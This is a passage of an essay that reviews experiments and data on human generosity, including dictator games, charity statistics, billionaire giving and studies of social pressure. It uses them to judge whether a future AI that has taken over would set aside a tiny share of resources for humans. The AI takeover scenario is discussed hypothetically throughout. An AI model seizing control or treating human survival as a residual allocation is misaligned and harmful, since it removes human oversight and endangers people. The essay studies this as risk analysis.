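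Students are an unusual sample, so Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014), in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, gave the same fifty-choice task to 1,002 adults in an internet panel that roughly reflects the diversity of the United States. These adults were less consistent than the students, with an average score of 0.86, compared with 0.60 for random choosers. They were also far more generous than the students, keeping about 65% of the tokens. By the statistical tests, 15% were selfish and 33% gave the stranger the same weight as themselves. About 28% leaned clearly towards efficiency (a σ above 1) and 24% towards equality (a σ below 1), while the data didn't show a clear leaning either way for the rest. The median estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.84. Age, sex, income, education and the other recorded characteristics together explained only about 5% of the variation in how much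 people kept.

Elites seem to put more weight on efficiency than other Americans do. Fisman and three colleagues (*Science*, 2015) studied 208 Yale law students sampled in 2007, 2010 and 2013, according to Harvard Law School's *Economic Inequality*. Boston University reports that the law students favoured efficiency over equality by four to one, compared with roughly three to two among Berkeley undergraduates and an even split among American adults. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) found that MBA students also redistributed less when redistribution wasted money, and that this response was about ten times as strong as in representative American samples.

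People who calculate better don't always substitute more readily, so we can't assume that a very capable AI would. Li, Casalino and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, tested 284 American doctors, whose average consistency of 0.96 was higher than that of medical students, the general public or high-earning graduates. The doctors balanced equality against efficiency almost exactly as the general public did, and 32% of them gave a stranger at least as much weight as themselves, against 15 to 17% of the other groups. In the sample of American adults, less educated people leaned more towards efficiency.

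### With donors' own money

In all these experiments, people divided money that the researchers had just given them. *Testing consumer theory* (Adena, Huck and Rasul, 2017) changed the price of giving for people donating their own money. In 2006 the Bavarian State Opera wrote to its customers asking for donations to a project for disadvantaged children. Some of the 18,725 recipients in the analysis learned only that an anonymous donor had pledged €60,000. Others learned that this donor would add either 50 cents or one euro to each euro they gave, or a flat €20 to any gift.

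Among those who gave, the average gift fell from €132 without matching to €101 with the half match and €92 with the full match, though the project received more each time. The full match halves the price of giving, and in the formula a 30% drop in spending at half the price corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.5, on the side that favours weak motives. The typical gift fell from €100 to €50 under the full match, so the project got €100 either way. Donors may have had a target in mind, or they may just like round numbers. The 0.5 is rough because different people received each letter and a few large gifts affect the averages.

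The people who gave nothing are a bigger problem for the formula. With any finite σ, an agent that cares at all gives at least a little, because it values the first cent so highly. But more than 95% of the recipients gave nothing. Even when a single euro would have brought the project €21, only 4.7% gave. Adena and colleagues concluded that the other 95% didn't care about the project. That conclusion seems hasty, since some presumably never opened the letter, and others may have cared about disadvantaged children but preferred another charity. If several causes are close substitutes, a donor can be reliably generous overall and still give nothing to a particular one. An AI that cared mildly about many kinds of creature could likewise give nothing to humans.

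### The spread and the two predictions

People don't show a single pattern, so neither camp can cite human nature as support. If an AI had a weight of one billionth on humans and one of the shapes that Andreoni and Miller estimated, the share it spent on them would depend heavily on σ. With the equalizers' σ of 0.74, it would spend about two ten-millionths of its resources on humans, roughly 200 times what Greenblatt thought necessary. With the efficiency-seekers' σ of 3, it would spend less than a billionth of a billionth, which is effectively nothing. The median American's σ would give about 25 billionths, which is enough. But a large minority of Americans have estimates above 1, which at this weight would give less than a billionth.

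At a weight of 1%, humans do much better. Any σ up to about 4.5 would give them a share of at least a billionth, and even the efficiency-seekers' σ would give them about a millionth. Only near-perfect substitution would leave them with nothing, and very few people behave that way consistently. Eleven of Andreoni and Miller's 176 students did, but only two or three people did in the sample of about a thousand adults. The critics' prediction therefore requires an AI that either maximizes more thoroughly than nearly all humans or gives humans a weight far below 1%. Both are quite possible. Greenblatt and Christiano were defending weights well below any that an experiment has measured, and at those weights the result depends heavily on σ.

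The experiments are also uninformative about very small weights. Fisman and colleagues note that they can't estimate σ separately for subjects who put a very high weight on themselves, because these subjects hardly give at any price, so there is almost no response to measure. The values of σ come from people who care a good deal about the stranger. Assuming that the same σ holds at a weight of one billionth means extrapolating across seven or eight orders of magnitude without any observations in that range.

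The units are too coarse as well. A student with a weight of 1% and a σ of 2 should pass on a hundredth of one token when dividing a hundred at equal prices. She will round this to zero, and Andreoni and Miller will classify her as selfish. Some of the 23% who kept everything may therefore have had the kind of weak motive at issue here. Andreoni and Miller acknowledged that students they had labelled perfectly selfish might respond to a wider range of prices. At the lowest price they offered, a student gave up a quarter of a unit for each unit the other person received. A student with a 1% weight and perfect substitutes would give nothing unless the price was below 1/99.

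Larger stakes would help, but so far they have been modest. The physicians could earn up to $250, the American adults $50 and the medical students $25. Li and colleagues set these amounts to roughly match an hour's pay for each group. A student who splits $7.50 equally with a stranger doesn't split her salary with him. She may apply one rule to money from an experiment and another to her own, in which case we can infer little from her σ in the game about how she would treat a fortune.

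The measurements do contain some signal, though. Li and colleagues report that medical students with lower measured altruism were more likely to choose high-paying specialties. *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016* (Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues, 2023) reports that people's choices in the first year strongly predicted their choices three years later, but that subjects whose household income had risen in the meantime had become more self-interested. If getting richer lowers the weight itself, even a person with ordinary CES preferences will give a smaller share as their income grows.

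## Whether giving keeps pace with wealth and stakes

For half a century, Americans have given away about 2% of GDP each year, even as the economy grew several times over. The share stayed between 1.7% and 2.2% from the late 1960s to 2016, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2017). It reached 2.3% in 2021 and was back at 2.0% in 2025, according to Foundation Source, a company that works with philanthropists. If the whole country were one agent with a weak concern for others, the share it spent on that concern would look stable.

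### What a steady total can hide

Some of this steadiness may come from how researchers estimate giving. They base most of the total on tax data and economic indicators, then revise it when final tax data arrive two or three years later, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*. A statistical model from the 1980s estimated individual giving partly from personal income and share prices. A model like that will tend to show giving keeping up with income even in a year when it didn't, so the older, revised figures are better evidence than the newest ones. The total also leaves out money that people give directly to each other. Economists who included such gifts for 1929 to 1959 got an average of 2.7% of national product.

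The total also combines different kinds of givers. Individuals gave 2.4% of their disposable income (what they have left after tax) in both 2000 and 2005. By 2023 this had fallen by nearly a third, to 1.7%, and it has hardly changed since (Uchida, 2026, *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends*). The total held up partly because foundations' share of all giving rose from 7% in the late 1980s to 18% in the early 2020s. Much of what foundations give comes from money that rich donors set aside years earlier, which has helped make up for the decline in new giving.

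The share of American households that give to charity has fallen. The Philanthropy Panel Study, which follows more than 9,000 households, found that two-thirds gave in 2000, 50.9% in 2018 and 46.9% in 2020, according to Indiana University's Lilly Family School of Philanthropy. Among those who gave, the average amount rose from $2,792 before the pandemic to $3,116 in 2020. The average across all households, including those that gave nothing, rose only from about $1,420 to about $1,460, so it hides the drop in how many gave.

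The decline may be smaller than the panel study suggests. *Charity*, a working paper that uses a different national survey, reports that about 47% of households gave $500 or more in both 1991 and 2021. But prices roughly doubled over that period, so if the survey didn't adjust the $500 threshold for inflation, a household could meet it in 2021 with a gift worth about half as much. The decline also includes people who can afford to give. Among affluent households, 91% gave in 2015 and 85% in 2022, and the proportion has fallen further since, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

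These dropouts may matter more than the steady average for the comparison with AI. A food bank can rely on average giving because other donors make up for those who stop. After a takeover, humans might depend on a single AI, and nobody could make up the difference if the share it gave them fell to zero.

People in richer countries generally give a smaller share of their income, as CAF found when comparing Europe with Africa. In 2024, people in low-income countries gave 1.45% of their income and those in high-income countries 0.7%, according to the Charities Aid Foundation (2025). In 2025, Nigerians gave 2.8% and people in the UK 0.7%, according to Civil Society's *UK drops to 75th most generous country in CAF rankings* (2026). (CAF's separate survey of local giving put the UK at 0.9%, so a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point means little.) People in rich countries still give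 larger amounts, because incomes differ between these countries by much more than giving shares do.

Comparisons between countries don't show that getting richer makes people less generous. People in rich countries also help strangers through their taxes, which surveys of giving don't count. When American economists in the 1950s counted government spending on social welfare as a kind of giving, their total passed 10% of national product. Countries also differ in religion and family obligations. It is safer to compare richer and poorer people within one country, and safer still to follow the same people as they get richer.

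### Income and wealth within one country

In the United States, the share of income people give varies little with how much they earn. *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions* (Meer and Priday, 2021) uses data from 10,665 households surveyed every other year from 2000 to 2016. The average share ranged from 1.44% to 2.01% across income groups, according to EconoFact's summary of the study, *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (2020).

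Earlier studies had often found a U-shaped curve, with the poorest and the richest giving the largest shares of their income. Meer and Priday traced the high figure for the poorest to a small number of unusual households. In their raw data, households with incomes of up to $11,200 gave away more than 33% of their income on average, but some of these households were wealthy. For example, a retired woman with $3 million in savings might have an income of $10,000 one year and give $30,000 to her church, which is 300% of her income but 1% of her wealth. A few such donors can raise an income group's average well above what most of its members give.

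The survey contains only two households with incomes above $2 million, so for higher incomes *Charitable giving* (Priday, 2020) uses tax tables, which are less detailed. In those tables, the share of income given rises with income. Families making $600,000 gave an average of about 2.3%, those making $2 million to $5 million gave 3.44%, and those making $10 million or more gave about 8.6%.

Tax relief explains some of this. A family that can deduct its gifts at a tax rate of 40% gives up 60 cents for each dollar the charity receives, so a gift of 3.4% of income costs it about 2%. Ordinary families, most of whom get no deduction, give close to that share. The richest earners' gifts of 8.6% would still cost them about 5%, so they seem to give up a larger share of income. Very high incomes often come from selling a company, though, and people may make their largest gifts in the year of the sale.

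The most useful results come from following the same households over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people. When a household's income rises 17%, from $60,000 to $70,000, it gives about 26% more, so its giving as a share of income rises by about 8%. When its wealth rises 33%, from $150,000 to $200,000, it gives only 9.8% more, so its giving as a share of wealth falls by about 18%. Each estimate holds everything else constant, so a household whose income and wealth grew together might well give a larger share of both.

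People seem to treat income as money they can give away and wealth as money they are keeping. A founder who got a pay rise would feel richer and might increase her regular donations. If her stock doubled on paper, she might not give any more, even if that gain were a hundred times larger than the pay rise. It is hard to say whether an AI's growing resources would be more like income or wealth. An AI that doesn't divide its resources into income and savings might give the same share of any gain.

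These estimates are also hard to reconcile with Fisman and colleagues' finding that people whose income had risen became more self-interested in dictator games. Both could be true if a richer household cares slightly less about others but gives more anyway because it has much less use for its next dollar. The samples and methods differ too much to be sure.

Psychologists have argued that rich people care less about others. *Having Less, Giving More*, a 2010 paper by Paul Piff and colleagues, reported four studies. In one, each participant divided ten points, worth money, with an anonymous partner, and those who placed themselves lower on a ladder of social standing gave more. In another, participants compared themselves with people at either the very top or the very bottom of society. Those compared with the top, who were made to feel lower in rank, thought people should give a larger share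 of their income to charity. Piff and colleagues suggested that people with less depend more on others and therefore notice their needs more.

In a 2021 study, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop tested the idea outside the laboratory. They deliberately misdelivered letters to rich and poor households in a Dutch city, judging wealth by the value of the home, and counted how many letters each group sent on to the intended recipient. Some envelopes visibly contained cash, and others a payment card that only the intended recipient could use. The households did not know they were in an experiment. Rich households were much more likely to send the letters on.

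In an earlier version of the paper, the three economists adjusted for the strains of poverty and for how much more a banknote is worth to a poor family, and found no difference in how much rich and poor cared about the stranger. If they are right, the two groups put the same weight on other people, and the rich behave better because they give up less by doing so. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, and it would support the more hopeful view of AI. However, both studies involved small favours. Someone may spend a few minutes returning a letter every time without ever giving away a noticeable part of a fortune.

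### Billionaires

Forbes estimates how much each of the 400 richest Americans has given away in their lifetime and divides it by their current wealth plus those gifts. It counts only money that has reached charities, not money still in foundations. In 2025 the figure for the whole group was 4.6%, down from 5% the year before, according to Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes*. Their combined wealth had grown by $1.2 trillion in a year, to $6.6 trillion, while their lifetime giving had grown by $32 billion, to $319 billion. By September 2026 their wealth had grown by another $1.4 trillion and the figure had fallen to 4%, according to *George Soros named worlds most generous billionaire* (Mark, 2026).

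Giving can fall as a share of wealth even when donors show fairly ordinary generosity. The extra $32 billion in giving was 2.7% of the extra $1.2 trillion in wealth. If we count a year's gain in wealth as income, as economists sometimes do, the 400 gave a slightly larger share of their income than most American families give of theirs. This comparison is rough, because people join and leave the list and Forbes sometimes learns of old gifts late. The share of their wealth that they gave fell because a fortune built over decades can grow by a fifth in one good year on the stock market, and almost nobody increases their giving that quickly.

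Giving also varies widely around the average. George Soros has given away 76% of his wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Warren Buffett has given about 32%, Jeff Bezos 1.85%, Elon Musk 0.06% and Larry Page 0.03%, according to ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026). Several people on the 2025 list admitted giving nothing. Of the 400 people on it, 74% had given less than 5% of their wealth, and only eleven had given 20% or more. Most of the money comes from very few people. The 25 biggest US givers had given $275 billion by the end of 2025, or 14% of their combined wealth, their lowest share since 2021, according to The Business Standard's *America’s most generous givers*.

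The 4% average would be a poor guide if we picked one agent at random from this group to have power over us, because the shares they give vary so much. Soros has given a share over two thousand times as large as Page's. Most of the 400 have given something, and even Page's 0.03% is 300,000 times as large as a one-billionth share. But a few have given nothing, although they could have given a million dollars without noticing.

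Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or when they die. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year, 32 were still billionaires in 2025, and their wealth had grown by 283% (Institute for Policy Studies, *New Report “Giving Pledge at 15” by the Charity Reform Initiative*, 2025). The institute, which wants higher taxes on the rich, called the pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable".

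The institute's own figures can be read more kindly. The 32 were worth $908 billion in 2025, so they must have been worth about $237 billion when they signed. The original signers have given about $206 billion in all, which is remarkably generous. It is most of what the 32 had in 2010, though it includes gifts by other signers and may include some from before the pledge. If their wealth had stood still, many of them would have kept their promise by now. But they got richer much faster than they gave, so they are falling behind in the share they have given. The $206 billion is less than a fifth of what the 32 now own plus those gifts.

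Most of the living signers still have time, since the pledge allows them to give at death. Buffett has promised more than 99% of his fortune and had given away about a third by age 95. But only eight of the 22 signers who had died had given away half or more, including bequests. One of them, Chuck Feeney, gave away his entire $8 billion while he was alive. Counting only lifetime gifts also understates total giving, because some gifts can come years after death. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, died in 2018, and his estate made a $3.1 billion gift in 2025, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026).

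An AI that meant to help humans later could not help those its factories had already killed. For the same reason, it matters whether the money donors set aside ever reaches anyone. About 80% of what the original signers gave went to private foundations, which can hold on to it. American law requires a foundation to spend about 5% of its assets a year. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median payout among the 144 foundations with more than $1 billion was 5.1% in 2024, while foundations in general earned an estimated 12% on their investments. The signers' foundations paid out more, with a median of 9.2% in 2023. The assets of the Lilly Endowment, now the largest American foundation, more than doubled after 2022 because of weight-loss drugs, and it paid out 3.4% in 2023, 3% in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

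A foundation exists to give money away and has no company or family to support, yet giving at many of the largest ones has stayed close to the legal minimum of 5% while their assets grew. Managers may be saving for future needs, and 5% of a larger fund is a larger amount. Still, this suggests that an organisation can hold on to resources meant for others for a very long time, even when no strong selfish goal competes for them.

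### From billions to galaxies

A billionth of Musk's $780 billion is $780, which is too small to appear in any of these records. These records can only show how the share of wealth people give changes as they get richer, up to a few hundred billion dollars.

The speed of that change matters a great deal if we try to extend it. Suppose an AI gives humans 1% of its resources when it controls one solar system, and that each further 1% of resources raises its giving by *e*%. An *e* of 1 is a constant share, and an *e* of 0 is a fixed amount. The galaxy example in the exchange with Greenblatt involved about 10^20 stars. When the AI controls all of them, humans' share will be

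0.01 × 10^(20(*e* − 1))

With an *e* of 1, the share is still 1%. It falls to 0.01% with an *e* of 0.9, and to a trillionth with an *e* of 0.5. With an *e* of 0.65, it is one billionth, which is Greenblatt's upper estimate of the share needed to keep humans alive.

The Forbes figures for 2025 give an *e* of about 0.5, since lifetime giving rose 11% while wealth rose 22%. Meer and Priday's estimate for household wealth gives about a third. Both are too low. But Meer and Priday's estimate for income gives about 1.5, which would mean the AI gave away more than it owned. A pattern from a 20% rise in wealth isn't a reliable guide to a rise of twenty orders of magnitude. The calculation does show that Greenblatt doesn't need the share to stay perfectly constant, and that a share which falls gently among humans could still fall to almost nothing in an AI. That would matter only for sacrifices that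 grow with the AI's prospects, such as accepting a delay.

### Higher stakes

Records of giving can't show what people would do if someone suddenly gave them a large sum. Experimenters have tested this with the sums they could afford. In their results, the share people give can fall even as the amount rises. For example, a person who gives $5 out of $10 and $300 out of $1,000 gives a smaller share of the larger sum but sixty times as much money.

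The largest gifts in such an experiment came from two wealthy donors, who gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ryan Dwyer and colleagues reported the results in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023). The recipients, recruited through Twitter, had three months to spend the money and reported what they bought. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including almost $1,700 in donations to charity. Half had to post about their spending publicly and half had to keep it private, which made little difference.

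The recipients gave 17% of this money to charity, while people worldwide give about 1% of their income. Several things could explain the gap. The $6,400 includes spending on family and friends, and the motive to help them isn't weak. People who have just received a gift from a stranger may feel they should pass some of it on, and these recipients knew that researchers would read their reports. People may also give away a windfall more easily than money they earned, and nearly all laboratory games have people divide windfalls too.

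Rich people can be extremely generous with small windfalls. In *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015), Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy ran dictator games with Dutch bank customers who had at least €1 million in their accounts. When the other player had a low income, the millionaires gave away about €71 of €100 on average, more than in any earlier study. They gave less in a version where the other player could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. This gives some reason to hope that powerful agents will be kind even to those who can't retaliate, although €71 is only 0.007% of €1 million.

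In a 2019 meta-analysis, Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay combined studies that ran the same game with different sums to test whether the stakes themselves change generosity. In dictator games, people gave a slightly smaller share when there was more to divide, but the amount they gave still rose steeply. In ultimatum games, where the other player can reject the offer, the stakes made little difference. Most of the sums were modest, however, and a drop in the share given that is too small to matter between $10 and $100 could matter a lot if it continued with each further tenfold increase.

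Television producers can afford larger sums than universities. At the end of each episode of the British game show *Golden Balls*, two contestants secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that person got everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. A contestant could therefore never win less by stealing than by splitting. In *Split or Steal?* (2012), Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler analysed the choices of 574 contestants. The jackpots averaged more than $20,000, and 53% of contestants chose to split.

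Contestants split more often when the jackpot was small by the show's standards. They treated hundreds of pounds, which would be a serious sum in a laboratory, as a trifle on a show where others played for tens of thousands. Van den Assem and colleagues called this "big peanuts". For larger jackpots, the proportion who split levelled off at around half.

If a sum looks small next to whatever else is on offer, people will give it up for the sake of decency, even when it would buy them a good deal. Greenblatt's relative caring would lead an AI to give up a galaxy in the same way, because one galaxy in a billion would seem trivial to it. His critics could reply that this is just insensitivity to scale, since £500 buys the same groceries whatever other people might have won. I would not put much weight on a game show either way, because contestants had just promised each other in front of an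 audience to split the money, and some may have cared mainly about how they looked.

People can even behave better as the temptation grows. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other places in 355 cities in 40 countries. The assistants told an employee they had found the wallet in the street, then left. The wallets were transparent and held a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some contained no money, and others contained the local equivalent of $13.45. Employees contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it.

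The researchers then raised the sum to $94.15 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland. Employees there reported 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one. Economists the researchers had asked to predict the results did not expect reporting to rise with the sum.

Cohn and colleagues gave two reasons. Employees cared somewhat about the owner, since they were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money when it also held a key, which is valuable only to its owner. They also didn't want to see themselves as thieves, and keeping a wallet with $94 feels more like theft than keeping an empty one.

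The second motive is different from generosity. The employee was asked to leave someone else's money alone, while a dictator in a laboratory game is asked to give away her own. Humans facing a powerful AI would be in the wallet owner's position, since they already have the Earth. If an AI had even a slight aversion to taking what belongs to others, we might underestimate how well it would treat us by looking at how much people give. But it would have to see the Earth as ours, and many people who would return a stranger's wallet have never thought of a forest as belonging to the animals in it.

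## How much giving depends on being asked or seen

The employees who returned lost wallets could probably have kept the money without anyone finding out. Most charity is less private, since somebody asks for the money and often somebody sees who gives. The founder may give her 1% mostly because she dislikes refusing the colleague who asks every December.

### Three reasons to give

Someone who cares only about the recipient wants the recipient to be better off and doesn't mind who pays. If the founder's one aim were for the food bank to have its $3,000, she would cut her gift by a dollar for each dollar that somebody else added. People don't seem to cut their gifts by that much. In papers from 1989 and 1990, the economist James Andreoni proposed that they also get a *warm glow*, a satisfaction from the act of giving itself. A person's utility then depends on her own consumption *x*, the total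 *G* that the charity receives, and her own gift *g*:

U = U(x, G, g)

A pure altruist cares about their own consumption (*x*) and the total amount given (*G*), while someone who gives only for the warm glow cares about their own consumption and the size of their own gift (*g*). *Avoiding the Ask* (Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman, 2017) calls warm glow a placeholder for more specific accounts of why giving feels good.

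*Social pressure* is the discomfort of refusing someone face to face. A person who gives for this reason may get no pleasure from it and would rather the collector had not come. The three motives can produce the same gift, but they should lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

| Why she gives | She knows when the collector is coming | Nobody can see what she does | Another donor covers the need |
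|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the recipient | Stays in, or sends the money | Gives as much | Gives less |
| Warm glow | Stays in, or sends the money if that feels as good | Gives as much | Gives as much |
| Social pressure | Goes out | Gives nothing | Still gives if asked |

Warm glow doesn't need an audience, so it should last longer than social pressure in an agent that nobody is watching. But it protects recipients less than concern for them does, because a gift that does no good could satisfy the giver just as much.

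### When the rules of the dictator game change

In a standard dictator game, one player divides money with another, who can't ask for any and usually never learns who the divider was. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that dictators still gave away about 28% of the money on average, although more than a third gave nothing.

But the experimenter can still see who gave what. In the 1990s, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran double-blind versions in which even the experimenter could not connect a choice to a person, and giving fell by about half. Other laboratories have found smaller drops or none.

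Some people will pay to leave a dictator game. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) offered dictators with $10 the chance to leave with $9, and the other person would then get nothing and never learn about the game. About a third accepted. A selfish dictator would have done better to stay and keep all $10, and one who cared about the other person could have stayed, kept $9 and given away $1. Leaving makes sense for someone who wants to keep the money but would feel bad about keeping it when the other person expected something.

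In John List's (2007) dictator game, both players received $5 and the dictator received another $5 to divide. When dictators could only give, about 70% gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, only about a third did. When they could take up to $5, about a tenth gave, and the average dictator took roughly $2.50.

A person who puts a fixed weight on the other player's payoff shouldn't behave like this. If she gives $1 in the ordinary game, she prefers having $9 while the other player has $6 to having $10 while the other has $5. Both outcomes are still available when she can also take, so she should still give something. Many of List's givers evidently wanted to avoid the meanest choice available, and keeping everything no longer looked mean once they could also take. Andreoni and Miller's consistency tests couldn't detect this because they didn't compare students'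 choices with and without the option of taking.

Nicholas Bardsley (2008) also found that subjects could switch from giving to taking when the game allowed it. He concluded that subjects in the ordinary game may give largely because they see that the experiment is about giving. Engel's analysis had found no significant effect of the option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) disagreed with how he had coded that option. When they reran the analysis, the option clearly reduced giving.

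Many dictators in List's experiment still took less than they could have. When both players had earned their money by working, most dictators neither gave nor took. Respect for what someone else has earned seems more robust than generosity with a windfall, which fits the evidence on returned wallets.

### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid giving by not finding out how their choices affect others. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, each dictator chose between $6 and $5 for herself. Her choice also determined whether the other player got $1 or $5, but she didn't know which option paid the other player more. She could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% of dictators didn't.

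She has a good reason to click and learn how her choice affects the other player if she cares about him or her, since the $6 option might be better for both of them. If she chooses fairly when she knows the effect but would rather not know, her fairness depends on being confronted with the harm. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, got the same result in a double-blind experiment, so people aren't avoiding the information only to look good to the experimenter.

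The effect has held up in larger samples. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues (2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. They found that, on average, 40% avoided the free information. When everyone had the information, 55% of choices were altruistic, compared with 39% when people could avoid it, or about 70% as many.

Some of those who didn't click may have been lazy or inattentive, but laziness doesn't explain why, in some studies, between 20% and 40% of people said they would pay to stay ignorant of harm to others (Reynolds, 2023, *Why do we engage in wilful ignorance?*). Vu and colleagues think many people want an excuse that lets them act selfishly and still think well of themselves. If so, people give anonymously partly out of concern for their self-image. An AI might have no self-image to protect, or might protect it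 as easily as these participants did.

### Warning people before the collector calls

Laboratory subjects have agreed to take part, and few can walk out. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, gave people an easier way to avoid being asked. They sent collectors to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago to raise money for either a respected local children's hospital or a hurricane research centre in another state. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before with the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick if the household didn't want to be disturbed.

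Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box by about a quarter. The plain flyer didn't change how many households gave, perhaps because keen donors stayed in while reluctant ones went out. The flyer with the box lowered the proportion that gave from 7.2% to 5.2% for the hospital and from 4.6% to 2.7% for the research centre. Nearly all the missing gifts were of $10 or less.

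Anyone who missed the collector could have posted a cheque or given online. One household did, and sent $25.

The result for the hospital is shaky. In the raw figures, more households gave to it when the flyer had a box (7.9%) than when there was no flyer (6.8%). The drop appears only after adjusting for the collector, date and neighbourhood, and it is statistically significant only when the two charities are combined.

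DellaVigna and colleagues then used a model to estimate how much of the money people gave freely. In the model, people feel discomfort when they give a collector less than $10, and the discomfort shrinks with each dollar they give. They estimated the discomfort of giving nothing to be worth $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the research centre. Each of the first ten dollars given to the hospital therefore relieves about 37 cents' worth of discomfort, so it in effect costs the giver only 63 cents. Their estimates imply that someone who would freely give the hospital $1 gives about $8 with a collector at the door.

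Without any pressure, the hospital would still have received an estimated 73% of the money and the research centre 82%. Only about half the donors were glad the collector had come, and the others would have preferred to give less or nothing.

The 73% and 82% may be too high, because the model fits the effect of the box poorly. It predicts that the box would reduce the number of gifts by about 5% for the hospital and 8% for the research centre. The measured drops were 28% and 40%, even though the model estimates that only about a third of households noticed and remembered the flyer. Those drops are imprecise, but if they are roughly right, pressure produced more of the giving than the model implies.

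The model also classes about three-quarters of households as having no altruism towards the charity, but DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish slight altruism from none, or even from spite. Someone who values a dollar for the hospital at 30 cents turns the collector away, just like a neighbour who values it at nothing. Many of these households could therefore have the kind of concern that Greenblatt and Christiano have in mind, too weak to prompt a $5 gift but strong enough to prompt a gift of a billionth of their resources.

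Doorstep gifts are also a small part of what people give. In a survey in the same area, respondents reported giving an average of $26 a year at the door, $66 by phone, $115 by mail and $295 in other ways, counting at most $1,000 per person in each category. Someone who hides from a collector may still give generously to a cause she chose herself.

### Another way into the shop

In December 2009, Andreoni and colleagues placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket near Boston. In some sessions the ringers rang their bells but didn't speak or look at anyone. In others they tried to make eye contact and said "please give today".

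When a ringer stood at only one door, having the ringer speak raised the number of givers by 55% and the amount given by 69%. It also led about a third fewer people to use that door. Hardly anybody avoided ringers who stayed silent.

Shoppers learned nothing new from the spoken request, since the bell and the red kettle already made the purpose obvious. Andreoni and colleagues think the request worked by arousing empathy. A shopper who knows that a request will move her may avoid it for the same reason a dieter avoids the cake counter. On this account, people can be kind and still use the other door to limit how often their kindness costs them money.

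The researchers accept that social pressure would produce much the same behaviour if refusing a person who has just spoken to you is harder than walking past a bell. Their figures suggest that most people who avoided the ringer wouldn't have given anyway and were mainly sparing themselves the discomfort of saying no, which fits social pressure at least as well as empathy. The difference matters for recipients because, if people avoid the ringer out of empathy, they have some real concern that a request can reach, whereas social pressure ends when the person asking is gone.

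One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers hadn't realised shoppers could also get in through a recycling area round the corner, so they had to infer how many did from the drop in traffic at the two main doors. They went back in 2013 to count shoppers with no bell ringers there and found nothing unusual about the days and times they had used. Trachtman, who had run the Boston experiment, later repeated it with colleagues at a supermarket in Anchorage, Alaska. Shoppers there also avoided the collector when the temperature was just above freezing, but not when it was 0°F (−18°C).

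Whether people avoid being asked therefore depends on how much effort it takes. In Boston the detour was about 70 feet, which took eight cents' worth of an average local worker's time. A very powerful agent could use an even smaller share of its resources to avoid ever hearing a request.

### What remains

For an agent that answers to nobody, the relevant figure is the share of giving that would continue without an audience. No experiment has measured this directly, because each removes only some of the pressure to give.

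Double-blind rules cut dictators' gifts by up to about half. When people can choose to stay ignorant, about 70% of altruistic choices remain. On the doorstep, between 60% and 72% of gifts survived the tick box. If anonymity and the option to stay ignorant worked independently, about 35% of giving would survive both, or roughly a tenth of the money in an average dictator game. More would survive if their effects overlap, which they probably do, since someone who gives out of embarrassment is likely to respond to both. A rough guess is that between a third and three-quarters of small, everyday giving doesn't depend on observers. The share could be much lower, because the taking experiments include a version by List in which dictators could take the most, and there net giving disappeared.

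If the founder's giving fell by two-thirds, she would still give about 0.3% of her income, so the drop would hardly matter to Greenblatt's argument. The number of people who stop giving entirely matters more, but the experiments are too coarse to measure it.

Anonymity removes the audience but not the prompt to give. Even in a double-blind game, the instructions mention another person and ask for a decision, and the Chicago flyers named a charity and a time. Very few people gave when they had to take the first step themselves. In Chicago there was a single online or postal gift, and in Boston there was no sign that shoppers went out of their way to find a silent bell ringer. They gave if they happened to be using that door. Some of them surely gave elsewhere that Christmas, but the concern that leads someone to drop a dollar in a kettle as she passes may be too weak to make her cross a car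 park to find one.

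## When the main goal crowds out smaller ones

The shoppers who gave to a bell ringer had a collector in front of them and a few seconds to spare. Busy people may ignore a much stronger prompt than a bell. A person can only do one or two things at a time, and a weak motive may not be on her mind when she acts. The formulas that turn a weight into a share would still give that motive a small share, because they assume that an agent compares its goals whenever it decides what to do.

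### The man in the alley

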